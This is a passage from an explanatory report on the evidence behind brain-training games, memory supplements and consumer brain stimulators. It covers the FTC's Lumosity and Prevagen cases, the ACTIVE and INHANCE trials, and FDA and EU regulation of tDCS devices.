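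*No effect of commercial cognitive training on brain activity* (2017) reports a smaller trial at the University of Pennsylvania by Joseph Kable and colleagues, who had no stake in the product. They assigned 128 young adults to ten weeks of either Lumosity or ordinary web-based video games that did not adapt to the player. The researchers hoped that training would make people more patient and less drawn to risk, which could help in treating addiction. They scanned participants' brains during choices between smaller immediate rewards and larger later ones. The training changed neither the choices nor the brain activity. Both groups improved on standard cognitive tests by about as much as people who retook the tests without training.

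| | Hardy and colleagues | Kable and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,715 analyzed, aged 18 to 80 | 128 young adults |
| Recruited from | Lumosity's free users | Outside the company |
| Comparison | Crossword puzzles | Video games, plus a retest of untrained people |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Cognitive tests | Lumosity ahead by 0.255 standard deviations | No advantage for Lumosity |

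A company spokesperson told WNYC's *More Bad News For Brain-Training Games* that it was "a giant leap" to conclude that cognitive training is no better than video games, because the study had focused on risk sensitivity in young adults. But the study also used general cognitive tests. A better objection is that the trial was too small to rule out the advantage Hardy's team had found, which was under 3 points. With 64 people in each group, the formula used for the invented memory-game trial gives an interval of about 5 points either side. Both results can be right, since Lumosity may give a small boost on computerized tests that resemble its games, among people who already like it. Neither trial supports the claims about work, school or dementia that the FTC had challenged.

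### After the settlement

Lumos Labs attributed the settlement to "marketing language that has been discontinued" in a statement quoted in Next TV's *Lumosity Ad Claims Draw $2M FTC Settlement*. Its new chief executive made the same point in November 2016, when Laura Entis interviewed the company for Fortune. According to Entis (2016), in *'Brain Game'-Maker Lumosity Forges Ahead After Reaching a $2 Million Settlement*, the FTC objected to the company's advertising, not to the product's quality.

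The FTC's case against Lumosity's maker concerned advertising, and the order does not stop the company from selling its games. The FTC alleged only that the company lacked evidence for its claims, and took no position on whether the games were good. But a brain-training program is worth buying only if it trains the brain, so the advertising claims were also claims about the product's quality.

The games stayed on sale and researchers kept studying them, often in ways that could not satisfy the order. *Real-world effectiveness of a widely available digital health program* (2025) followed commercial Lumosity users who said they had received a diagnosis of ADHD. It mainly found that people who trained more between tests improved more, both on the tests and on a scale of attention. But users chose how much to train, as did the customers in *Transfer of learning*, another analysis of the company's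 data. People whose attention was improving for some other reason may have found it easier to keep playing. In Hardy's trial, people who did crossword puzzles more often also gained more, so this pattern is weak evidence that the games caused the improvement. The order requires randomized testing before Lumos Labs can advertise a benefit for ADHD, and neither study randomized its participants.

The FTC pursued several smaller sellers of brain training around the same time. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Still Paying Attention* (2016), a law firm's note, treats the Lumosity case as a follow-up to the January 2015 settlement with Focus Education, which had promised parents that its computer game Jungle Rangers would improve their children's concentration, behavior and school performance. Later in 2015, the owners of Ultimeyes, a vision-training app, paid $150,000 to settle charges that they lacked sound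 evidence for claiming that science had shown the app to improve eyesight. LearningRx, a chain of training centers, paid $200,000 in 2016 over its claims of clinically proven benefits for conditions including autism and dementia, and its promises of better grades and higher earnings. On its page about *Prevagen*, the consumer group Truth in Advertising counts nearly 70 FTC actions over deceptive brain claims since 1995.

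### Prevagen and the trial that missed

Prevagen contains apoaequorin, a synthetic version of a protein found in jellyfish. Quincy Bioscience advertised Prevagen nationally as clinically shown to improve memory within 90 days, and told consumers that a large, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial had found significant improvements. Quincy ran this trial, which it called the Madison Memory Study, between 2009 and 2011, with 218 participants and nine cognitive tasks.

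According to the FTC's *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the Prevagen group did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any of the nine cognitive tasks. Quincy's researchers then divided the participants into smaller groups and ran dozens of further comparisons. Most also showed no significant benefit, and the company built its advertising on the few that showed one. The brief is one side's account, though the jury reached the same view of the claims.

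The few successes are even more suspect than the home brain-stimulation device's one good result out of eight, and for the same reason. If researchers run 30 independent tests of a useless product at the 5% threshold, they have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one "significant" result, and they should expect one or two. On average, half of these false alarms favor the product, and only those are useful to a seller. The chance of at least one favorable false alarm is still about 53% (1 − 0.975³⁰).

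Real subgroups overlap, so 30 comparisons from the same 218 people are not independent, and the true chance of at least one false positive is lower. If they amounted to 10 independent tests, the chance of a false positive in either direction would be about 40%. The usual remedy is to require a smaller p-value when there are more tests. The simplest version, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 30 comparisons would need p below 0.0017. Quincy made no correction. Hardy's trial is much stronger on this point because its primary outcome had a p-value far below any such threshold.

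Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who testified against Quincy, compared choosing subgroups after seeing the data to picking the winner of a horse race once the race is over. Quincy said in its defense that it had relied on people with normal memory or only mild impairment, the people the supplement was meant for. That could have been a good reason to study them. A company that suspects its product helps one type of person can run a second trial on people of that type, with one outcome named in advance, to test whether the first result was luck.

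The Madison study could have missed a small real effect. If the 218 participants had been split evenly, the formula would give an interval of about 4 points either side of the estimate on an IQ-style scale. But the burden of proof was on Quincy, which had advertised a benefit its trial had not found.

The advertising also included a graph of the study's results that left out the placebo group and data that did not fit the overall trend line, as Quincy's market development director confirmed at trial. Viewers saw only how much people had improved while taking Prevagen, which is misleading in the same way as the 8-point gain in the invented trial.

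### Seven years to a verdict

The FTC and New York sued Quincy Bioscience over Prevagen in January 2017, and the trial judge dismissed the case that September. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that supported the appeal, the judge held that the plaintiffs had not shown the memory claims to be wrong, only that analyzing subgroups after the fact increased the risk that they were wrong. The statistical point was correct, but the ruling would have excused almost any advertiser who kept testing subgroups until one showed a benefit. The Second Circuit revived the case in February 2019 in *FTC v. Quincy Bioscience Holding Co*, but its short order does not bind later courts.

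A jury heard New York's claims in early 2024. The trial lasted 12 days, according to *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mintz. The judge had refused to rule in advance that memory claims need a randomized trial, leaving that question to the experts. Mary Sano, who directs Alzheimer's research at Mount Sinai's medical school, testified that these claims did need one, because a treatment cannot be shown to work in people by animal studies, test-tube studies, or studies whose participants know they are taking the product. Quincy had added vitamin D to Prevagen in 2016 without running any study of the new formula. The company's own nutrition expert conceded that the vitamin D studies did not show better memory in the general population.

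The jury considered four claims that Prevagen had some benefit, such as improving memory, and four matching claims that the benefit was "clinically shown." It found that all eight lacked competent and reliable scientific evidence and had a tendency to deceive. But it found only the pair about memory problems associated with aging to be materially misleading, meaning likely to affect what a reasonable consumer does. This is hard to understand, since people buy memory supplements to improve their memory.

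Despite the split, in November 2024 the judge ordered Quincy to stop making all eight statements, including the other six, and any like them. In December the judge clarified that the ban applied nationwide. To prevent similar violations, courts may ban more than the exact conduct that broke the law, a practice called *fencing in*. The judge thought this was necessary because Quincy had kept using the statements after the verdict.

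Quincy paid no penalty under this judgment. The FTC had lost its claim for money in 2021, after the Supreme Court ruled in a different case that the provision it had sued under allows injunctions but not repayment to consumers. The FTC had used the same provision to obtain a $50 million judgment against Lumos Labs in 2016, but could no longer do so. New York could still seek money under its own laws, but the judge refused to award any. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Brain Claims Enjoined*, the judge reasoned that Quincy would lose years of accumulated goodwill by losing all eight statements at once.

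Both sides appealed, and three judges heard the arguments on February 26, 2026. Quincy objected that the injunction was "punishment without liability" for the six statements on which, in its view, the jury had acquitted it. The FTC replied that the jury had found all eight statements unsupported. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) reports that the judges pressed Quincy on whether "acquitted" was the right word, and that two of them were concerned that the trial judge had given little explanation for refusing to award money to New York. Quincy also disputes the scientific finding, and blamed the order on "a misreading of the law and science" in a press release quoted in MedShadow's *The Regulatory Loopholes Behind Prevagen's Rise*. When that article appeared in 2026, both sides were still awaiting a decision, and Prevagen was apparently selling well.

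## The ACTIVE trial of training for older adults

The order against Lumos Labs lets the company advertise protection against dementia if it has randomized, adequately controlled trials in people. Such a rule is fair only if a product that worked could meet it. Of the exercises sold as brain training, speed-of-processing training has probably come closest to meeting the standard. This training teaches people to take in visual information faster, and Posit Science sells a version in BrainHQ. The evidence comes mainly from the Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE) trial, which began in 1998. Researchers followed its participants for about 20 years.

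With money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, the researchers recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in six metropolitan areas. They excluded people who already had significant cognitive problems. A computer randomly assigned about 700 people to each of four groups:

- The memory group learned strategies for remembering verbal material.
- The reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series.
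- The speed group used a computer program that showed objects for shorter and shorter times as they improved. In the version now in BrainHQ, the player identifies an object in the center of the screen and also notes where another one appeared near the edge.
- The control group had no training and no contact with the researchers apart from the tests.

The trained groups met in small classes for up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned some of the people who had attended at least eight sessions to receive *booster sessions*, with up to four about a year after the start and up to four more two years later. Someone who attended every session had at most 22 or 23 hours of training.

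*OVERVIEW OF THE ACTIVE STUDY AT 20 YEARS* (Willis and Rebok, 2019) describes the trial's purpose as testing whether training basic mental abilities helps older people stay independent. Dementia was not its original subject. The primary outcome, according to *Incident Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Difficulty in Older Adults*, was how well people managed the everyday tasks needed to live independently.

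### Trained skills and everyday tasks

The training clearly improved the skills it exercised. *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that right after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved at the skill they practiced. All three groups kept a benefit for five years, but after ten years only the speed and reasoning groups still had one. The speed group's advantage at ten years was 0.66 standard deviations, or about 10 points on an IQ-style scale. According to *Enhancing Cognitive Function in Older Adults through Processing Speed Training*, 70.7% of that group still scored at or above their starting level, compared with 48.8% of the controls.

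Hope and attention cannot easily explain these gains, because the three trained groups had the same number of classes and each kind of training mainly helped the skill it taught. Each group therefore served as an active control for the others. But the gains are near transfer, since the speed tests, like the speed training, required people to spot and identify briefly shown objects. *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia*, an early review, cited ACTIVE as an example of training whose benefits stay with the trained skill.

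The evidence on everyday life is weaker. *Long-term studies in cognitive training for older adults* reports that five years after training, people in the trained groups, especially the reasoning group, reported less decline in managing daily tasks. At ten years, all three trained groups reported less decline than the controls. These are self-reports compared with a control group that received nothing, the combination most open to expectation effects. *Effect of Cognitive Training on Daily Function in Older People*, a review of 13 studies that includes ACTIVE's ten-year data, found none that showed a change in people's ability to live independently.

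Driving records show that people with speed or reasoning training had fewer at-fault crashes over six years, but more crashes in which they were not at fault. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* notes that their total number of crashes was no lower.

Another analysis, *COGNITIVE TRAINING ATTENUATES AGE-RELATED DECLINE IN PHYSICAL FUNCTION ACROSS 10 YEARS* (Sprague, Phillips and Ross, 2019), examined physical abilities such as grip strength and turning around. The assigned groups did not differ. A benefit of speed training appeared only when the researchers analyzed people by the training they actually received. People who keep coming to classes are often healthier than people who stop, so this benefit could reflect who attended. The same problem affects the claims about dementia.

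### Dementia after ten and twenty years

In 2017, Edwards and colleagues reported that people assigned to speed training had a 29% lower risk of dementia over ten years. This corresponds to a *hazard ratio* of 0.71, the rate of new cases in the trained group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.998 and a p-value of 0.049, so a difference of a few cases would probably have made the result statistically insignificant. Edwards's team also identified dementia partly from participants' test performance, so the training might have raised some scores without affecting the disease.

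Coe's team avoided that problem with insurance records from Medicare, the public health program for Americans over 65. They linked participants to claims from 1999 to 2019 and used a standard set of diagnosis codes to identify dementia. The method correctly classifies about 85% to 90% of people with dementia and a similar share of those without it. The doctors who made the diagnoses had no part in the trial, and the records continued after people dropped out of it. The analysis covered only 2,021 people, mainly because 725 others had private Medicare plans, whose records are incomplete. About three-quarters of the 2,021 died during the follow-up.

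| Group | Received a dementia diagnosis | Hazard ratio against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| Memory, everyone | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning, everyone | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed, with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed, eligible but no boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |
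| Speed, fewer than eight sessions | 26 of 47 (55%) | not given |

The February 2026 headlines came from the result in the fifth row. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) describes the difference between 49% and 40% as a 25% reduction, but 40% is only 18% lower than 49%. The 25% comes from the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis among people who were still alive and undiagnosed. Nine fewer diagnoses per 100 people over 20 years would still be a remarkable effect for 23 hours of exercises.

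Random assignment best protects the comparison between whole groups, and in that comparison the speed group did not differ significantly from the controls. It also did no better than the memory and reasoning groups. Perhaps any training helps a little, or regular meetings do, or the control group did slightly worse by chance. Speed training may still work, because the interval includes reductions of up to 28%, but the result does not confirm the ten-year finding, which was about the whole speed group.

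### The group with boosters

The boosted speed group includes only people who attended at least eight sessions, while the control group includes everyone assigned to it. Across the three kinds of training, 52% of people who attended fewer than eight sessions later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who attended eight or more. Some of the people who attended fewer sessions may already have been in decline.

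This objection is correct, but its effect is small. About one trained person in ten missed the cutoff. If the control group had the same share of such people, with the same extra risk, leaving them out would lower its rate from 49% to about 48%.

Coe and colleagues also addressed the objection by comparing eligible people randomly assigned to boosters with eligible people who were not. In the speed group, the hazard ratio was 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. This comparison is the fairest test of the boosters, and its result is borderline significant. The ratios were 0.95 for memory and 0.91 for reasoning, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. Before adjustment for age, health and other factors, the boosted reasoning group also had a significantly lower rate than the controls (0.79, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.98). The contrast between speed training and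 the other two types is therefore less sharp than the paper's summary suggests.

It is also slightly odd that ten classes of speed training without boosters had no visible effect on dementia, while eight more classes apparently made a large difference. Coe's team suggest that a larger dose may matter, or that boosters may strengthen the training by keeping the exercise hard as people improve. They also note that the speed program trained a skill through practice, whereas the other two groups learned explicit strategies. Any of these explanations could be true, but we can't distinguish them from luck using this trial.

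The paper is unclear about who belongs in the boosted group. Its abstract refers to people who completed one or more booster sessions, but its results section refers to people assigned to receive them. If the group consists of people who attended, healthier participants may again have selected themselves into it.

Coe's team registered their analysis in advance, but the registration did not mention boosters. They say the omission was inadvertent and that boosters had been part of the trial from the beginning. This is a fair reply, since the researchers assigned boosters at random long before anyone could know who would develop dementia. But it does not show that the team had always meant to judge the effect on dementia by the boosted group.

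They concede that ACTIVE has produced many papers, which creates many chances for a false positive, but consider the risk low because nobody had analyzed its Medicare data before. This reply is weaker, because the paper compares nine groups or subgroups with the controls, and its one significant result has a p-value of about 0.02 (calculated from its confidence interval), which would not survive a correction for multiple testing. *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019) reports that ACTIVE researchers have also planned to study participants' health costs and credit scores.

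The lack of contact with the control group matters less here than it did for the self-reports. Expecting a benefit might improve someone's opinion of their memory, but it is unlikely to prevent a dementia diagnosis for 20 years. However, Marilyn Albert, a co-author of the 2026 paper, told NBC News that the result was "not at all what I would have expected" (Syal, 2026). A surprising result needs stronger evidence, and this one comes from a subgroup.

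### INHANCE and the sellers

*Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (Attarha, 2025) reports on INHANCE, a newer trial that looked for a biological effect that might explain the benefit. Posit Science ran it with McGill University in Montreal. The 92 healthy participants, all 65 or older, were assigned either 35 hours of BrainHQ speed exercises or the same amount of ordinary computer games, such as a version of solitaire. The design was good because both programs ran on the same website and the consent form presented both as cognitive training. The control group played for longer, averaging 66 hours against the training group's 41.

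The primary outcome came from brain scans that measure nerve endings that release acetylcholine, a chemical messenger important for attention and memory. In one brain region, the scan signal rose by 2.3% in the speed group and 0.7% in the games group. The rise within the speed group was significant (p = 0.03), but the difference between the groups was not (p = 0.28). The team also examined three smaller parts of the region, and one showed a significant difference between the groups. The groups did not differ on a general test of mental control. On tests modeled on the exercises, the speed group scored 1.53 and 0.90 standard deviations higher.

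Attarha's team found the rise they had predicted between the start and end of speed training. This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the invented memory game's 8-point gain, and it does not use the trial's excellent control group. The publicity relied on it anyway. In McGill University's *researchers at the neuro show a brain exercise yields benefits*, the senior author says the training restored this chemical system to levels typical of someone ten years younger. That figure compares the 2.3% gain with a normal decline of about 2.5% per decade. Relative to the games group, the gain is 1.6%, or about six years, with an interval from five years older to 18 years younger. Three members of Attarha's team work for Posit Science and own shares in it. Karlene Ball, a co-author of the 20-year ACTIVE paper, also owns stock in the company.

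Posit Science presents the evidence with few of these qualifications. Its customer article *Breakthrough* (2026) cites a 25% cut in dementia risk in its title. A July 2026 press release presented ACTIVE and INHANCE together with ENACT, a trial of 53 people, as three parts of one story. In ENACT, a blood protein related to Alzheimer's improved after speed training, but Wong (2026) reports in New Scientist that the change appeared in men but not in women. Posit Science also says that ACTIVE reduced the incidence of Alzheimer's, although Coe's team counted Alzheimer's and other dementias together. ACTIVE's participants trained in supervised classes, where they discussed how to use the skill in daily life, while a BrainHQ customer normally trains alone.

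Sellers of other products have also cited the result. *Can 22 Hours of Cognitive Training Cut Your Dementia Risk*, from Cogmed, a company that sells working-memory exercises, calls the reduction "a remarkably good deal". No group in ACTIVE did Cogmed's exercises, and the group that trained memory showed no significant reduction in dementia.

### What would count as a pass

A regulator or buyer who applied the same rules to speed training as to Lumosity would accept some of its claims. A large randomized trial that compared groups and found a substantial effect supports the claim that about ten classes make older people faster at spotting things, with an advantage that lasts ten years. An advertiser could also truthfully say that in one long trial, people who had speed training with boosters received fewer dementia diagnoses, provided it added that the speed group as a whole showed no significant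 reduction. The present evidence does not support an unqualified promise of a 25% lower dementia risk.

Rejecting the whole field because other companies exaggerated would be as careless as accepting the promise. If evidence could never change our judgment, companies would have no reason to pay for good trials. Agreeing on what counts as success is also easier before a result arrives, and a suitable trial is under way.

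The Preventing Alzheimer's with Cognitive Training study (PACT) has up to $44.4 million in expected NIH funding. The University of South Florida's *USF awarded five-year, $44.4 million NIH grant* (2021) describes it as the largest trial yet to test whether computer training can prevent dementia in older adults. Participants do about 45 hours of exercises at home over three years. A copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah shows that the comparison group does other stimulating computer activities and the primary outcome is a clinical diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment or dementia after three years. PACT therefore has an active control, and it specified dementia as part of its primary outcome in advance, which ACTIVE did not. But a null result after three years would not rule out a benefit that takes a decade to appear.

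A significant difference between PACT's two groups on that outcome would strongly support the claim that the training delays cognitive impairment. The registration listed January 31, 2026 as the completion date, but participants were still returning for their last assessments when a researcher told the University of South Florida St. Petersburg that "we don't have results yet".

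## Brain stimulation devices sold to consumers

Companies that sell brain stimulators promise improvement for much less effort than the 45 hours of exercises in PACT. The customer wears a headset for about 20 minutes while it passes a weak electric current through the scalp. Most of these headsets use *transcranial direct current stimulation* (tDCS), a technique that became popular with researchers after 2000. Minarik, Berger and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Sample Size for Reproducibility of tDCS Effects*, counted more than 500 journal articles on it from 2015 alone. Researchers still disagree about whether a session helps healthy people think.

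### How the current is supposed to work

A tDCS device has two or more electrodes, usually sponges soaked in salt water. A constant current of one or two milliamps enters the head at the positive electrode, the *anode*, and leaves at the negative one, the *cathode*. The current is too weak to make neurons fire by itself. According to the usual account, it slightly changes the voltage across their membranes, which brings neurons under the anode closer to firing, so they respond more readily to other signals, and makes neurons under the cathode respond less readily. Studies of working memory usually place the anode over the left prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people hold information in mind.

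Much of this account comes from experiments on the motor cortex, which controls movement. The results of cognitive tests have been harder to predict. *Hits and misses* (Berryhill, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which performance got better or worse whichever way the current flowed, and reports some of the group's own failed replications. For a device to help a buyer, the current has to change how readily neurons fire, and that change has to improve something the buyer cares about. Evidence that the current affects neurons does not establish that improvement.

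### Headsets for gaming, mood and sport

Foc.us sold its headset to people who wanted to play video games better. Halo sold athletes headphones with electrodes over the motor cortex, to wear while training. Thync promised calm or energy on demand. Its device sent pulses of current to nerves in the skin, so research on tDCS has little bearing on it.

Thync's own researchers published experiments in which stimulation reduced signs of stress, and Halo publicized tests on small groups of athletes, including ski jumpers. Sellers could also point to many laboratory studies, though most used other equipment. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* summarizes one of these studies, in which US Air Force personnel watched four tasks on one screen. The ten who received real stimulation performed about 30% better than those who did not. If the comparison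 group was also ten people, the formula used for the invented memory-game trial gives an interval of about 13 IQ-style points either side of the result. Such a study justifies a larger trial, but it does not show what another company's headset does for gamers at home.

### An independent test of foc.us

Steenbergen, Sellaro and colleagues (2015), in *“Unfocus” on foc.us*, tested the headset as its maker intended. Each of 24 students at Leiden University attended two sessions, one with 20 minutes of real stimulation at 1.5 milliamps and one with a *sham*, in which the headset switched itself off after 30 seconds. Half the students did a memory test during the stimulation and half did it immediately afterwards. The test was a letters-only n-back, with *n* set to 2 and then 4.

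The students spotted 75% of the matching letters with real stimulation and 78% with the sham (p = 0.027). The gap is close to four percentage points before rounding, or about three extra misses among the 84 matching letters in a session. The students' speed and false alarm rate did not change.

The study found no sign of the advertised benefit, but its evidence of harm is weaker than headlines could make it sound. The confidence interval for the harm, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about half a point to seven points. Steenbergen's team put the probability that the effect was real, given their data, at 0.76, or odds of about three to one. They tested speed, hits and false alarms and found a difference only in hits, and testing several measures makes a chance difference more likely. A seller's claim of a three-point gain based on similar evidence would deserve the same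 criticism.

The team concluded that foc.us could not replace the certified devices that earlier studies had used successfully. However, they did not test a certified device alongside it, so a certified device might not have worked either.

### Does one session help healthy people?

Early studies of brain stimulation and working memory found different effects. *Transcranial direct current stimulation for memory enhancement*, a 2014 review, describes experiments in which stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex made people more accurate on an n-back test. In another experiment, ten volunteers became faster but no more accurate, and in a third, people became slower. A researcher who expects an improvement can find one in either accuracy or speed, and if neither improves, can always try a different current or electrode position.

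In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled the studies of single stimulation sessions in healthy adults. They ran 59 analyses and found no reliable effect on any kind of thinking. Researchers who use the technique objected to the method, chiefly because the pooled studies differed so much. If stimulation works only at a certain site and strength, an average over all the studies could hide the benefit.

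Later work has raised this objection again. *Transcranial direct current stimulation neuromodulates intracranial cognitive evoked activity in humans* (2025) used electrodes that doctors had already implanted in the brains of people with epilepsy. One 20-minute session changed the brain's electrical response to faces, and the change lasted for at least a few minutes after the current stopped. The researchers argue that Horvath's result does not prove that single sessions do nothing, because the studies behind it varied in the abilities tested, the control conditions and the stimulation itself. The study is good evidence that the current reaches the brain and has some effect there, but it does not show that anyone recognized faces better, and better performance is what customers pay for.

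The objection also creates a problem for the sellers. If the benefit depends on the right electrode position, stimulation strength and task, a company cannot rely on results from a laboratory that used different ones. It would have to test its own headset.

Another dispute is about which studies get published. In 2017, Jared Medina and Samuel Cason analyzed published tDCS studies of cognition and working memory using a *p-curve*, which shows how the p-values of statistically significant results are distributed. If a treatment does nothing, p-values are spread evenly, so only a fifth of those below 0.05 will also be below 0.01. If the treatment works and the studies are large enough to detect the effect four times out of five, about three-quarters of the significant results will be below 0.01. A cluster of p-values just under 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses and reported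 the one that gave a significant result.

Medina and Cason found little or no sign of a real effect and estimated that the typical study had a very low chance of detecting one. *Sex Does Matter!*, a 2026 review of whether tDCS affects men and women differently, accepts that these problems make claims about subgroups especially easy to over-interpret. Quincy Bioscience's subgroup claims raised the same difficulty. Studies too small to establish an average effect are much too small to show that the effect exists only in women, or only with one electrode position.

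A flat p-curve cannot prove that stimulation never works, because a few true findings could be hidden among many false ones. Some studies report gains. In *Anodal tDCS augments and preserves working memory beyond time-on-task deficits*, Karthikeyan, Smoot and Mehta (2021) gave 32 adults ten minutes of stimulation during an hour-long memory test and found that it improved their performance. By contrast, *Limits to tDCS effects in language* reports a series of experiments in which stimulation had no effect on how healthy people retrieved words. It concludes that journals' preference for significant results and researchers' lack of interest in replication have given the field a false sense of effectiveness.

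Pooled results from patients suggest how large a real effect might be. *Efficacy of non-invasive brain stimulation on cognitive functioning in brain disorders*, a 2020 meta-analysis, combined 28 samples totaling 939 people and found that tDCS improved working memory by 0.17 standard deviations (p = 0.021), or about 2.5 points on an IQ-style scale. If healthy people gained as much, a trial comparing two groups would need about 270 people in each for its confidence interval to exclude zero. Few tDCS experiments are close to that size.

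Researchers have been less confident about enhancement than the companies were. In a survey published in 2015, *Researchers’ perspectives on scientific and ethical issues with transcranial direct current stimulation*, they rated the technique less effective for enhancement than for research or treatment. Senior researchers were more sceptical than junior ones.

### Telling the real current from the sham

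A sham is easier to make for tDCS than for brain training. People feel tingling or itching mainly when the current starts, so a sham turns the current on briefly and then fades it out. The participant feels the start of a session but gets almost none of the stimulation. If participants cannot tell whether they received the real stimulation or the sham, their expectations should be equal.

Participants often feel a difference between real and sham stimulation. In the foc.us experiment, students rated stinging at 3.4 out of 5 with the real current and 2.5 with the sham, and burning at 3.0 and 2.5. Steenbergen and colleagues report that no student could tell which session was real. But nobody had told the students that one session would be a sham, so they had little reason to suspect it. Only the participants were blinded, so the experimenters knew which session was real.

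*A review on the reporting and assessment of adverse effects* finds that healthy people in studies of a more focused form of tDCS usually report tingling and itching under both active and sham stimulation. Feeling these sensations is therefore unlikely to reveal which condition a participant is in, but their strength might, because participants who know that a sham exists can compare a mild itch with what they expected.

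Failed blinding can bias a result in either direction. Expectation effects would make the device look better than it is, but a stinging scalp may distract people and make it look worse. The foc.us results are weak evidence of such distraction. Students who did the memory test while wearing the active headset lost about five percentage points compared with the sham, and those who did it afterwards lost about three. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, and discomfort cannot easily explain a loss on a test taken after the current had stopped.

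### A wellness claim and a medical claim

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. It decides whether a product is one mainly by its *intended use*, which it judges from the seller's claims. The same equipment can therefore need the FDA's permission or not, depending on its advertising. Saying that a product treats depression is a medical claim, but a company that says its product sharpens concentration may be able to present it as a "general wellness" product.

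The FDA set out its policy on low-risk wellness products in 2016, revised it in 2019 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. Under the current version, *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to check whether a product complies with the rules for devices if the product is sold only for general wellness and presents a low risk. Claims to improve mental acuity, concentration, problem-solving, multitasking or the capacity to learn count as general wellness claims.

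Brain stimulators fail the second. Among its examples of products that are not low risk, the FDA lists a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory, because of the danger from electrical stimulation. The four combinations come out like this:

| Product and claim | Type of claim | Does the wellness policy cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer game that improves concentration | Wellness | Yes |
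| Computer game that treats autism | Medical | No |
| Brain stimulator that improves memory | Wellness | No, because of the risk |
| Brain stimulator that treats depression | Medical | No |

Under the FDA's policy, a company can keep a brain-training game out of the agency's review by avoiding medical language, but the same tactic does not work for a headset. However, the policy is guidance without the force of law. The FDA has not promised to leave alone products that fall outside it, but they are not automatically banned. Foc.us, Thync and Halo all reached customers while the agency was developing or applying this policy.

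The 2026 version of the FDA's general wellness policy generally gives companies more leeway, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's note *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). Most of the new text concerns wearable sensors that estimate things like blood pressure, and the example about memory and neurostimulation remains in force. The FDA also warns that coverage by the policy does not mean a product has been shown to work. The FTC requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, however the FDA classifies a product.

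State regulators can act too. In 2013, TDCS Device Kit, a company in Petaluma, California, recalled a home kit it had sold online since November 2012. *CDPH warns consumers not to use TDCS Home Device Kit*, in Lake County News, reproduces the California health department's warning. Inspectors had found that the company did not follow manufacturing standards for medical devices and that its labels lacked adequate directions and warnings. The department listed possible harms, including seizures and cardiac arrest, but knew of no injuries. It objected that nobody had established the kit's safety or effectiveness, which put the burden of proof on the company.

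### Europe's highest risk class

The European Union closed the gap between wellness and medical claims by extending its medical device law to certain products with no medical purpose, including brain stimulators. The ordinary rules for assigning risk classes refer to medical purposes, so these stimulators fell by default into class I, the lowest. In July 2022, six countries asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) moved them to class III, the highest.

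An independent body must now assess a non-medical stimulator before its maker can sell it, and must confirm that the product "achieves the intended performance" and that its risks are as low as possible. American law requires less of wellness products, whose sellers normally show their evidence to a regulator only after a complaint or an investigation.

To justify the change, the Commission listed possible side effects, from headaches to seizures and atypical brain development, and argued that unintended changes to the brain may be hard to reverse. PlatoScience, a Danish maker of stimulators, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The company said only five of the Commission's sources concerned brain stimulation, four of them from 2013 or 2014. The European Society for Brain Stimulation also said it "strongly opposes" the decision, according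 to NeuroNews.

Critics found it odd that equipment for healthy customers could end up in a higher class than the same equipment for patients. The Commission answered that people use non-medical products without a health professional, so the products should carry little or no risk. This is reasonable because a patient also has an expected medical benefit to set against the risk. PlatoScience made a stronger objection, that the regulation described the risks as inherent in the technology. The company said that ethics boards had begun to cite those risks when reviewing medical research.

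In its *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, the European Ombudsman took no view on whether class III was right, but found that the Commission had not checked whether its evidence was up to date. The law allows reclassification based on new scientific evidence. The Commission, which requires good evidence from companies, had relied on the list that the six countries sent and had not looked for contrary evidence.

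In its reply, the European Commission agreed to ask its scientific committee for an opinion, and the Ombudsman closed the case in April 2024. The committee published a preliminary opinion in December 2025. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Health hazards and risks of brain stimulators for non-medical purposes*, the committee found strong evidence that stimulation is safe under professional supervision and current safety guidelines. It found little information about non-medical use and was concerned about people using do-it-yourself devices at home. The safety record that manufacturers cite comes from supervised sessions, but their customers mostly use the devices without supervision.

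### A headset approved for depression

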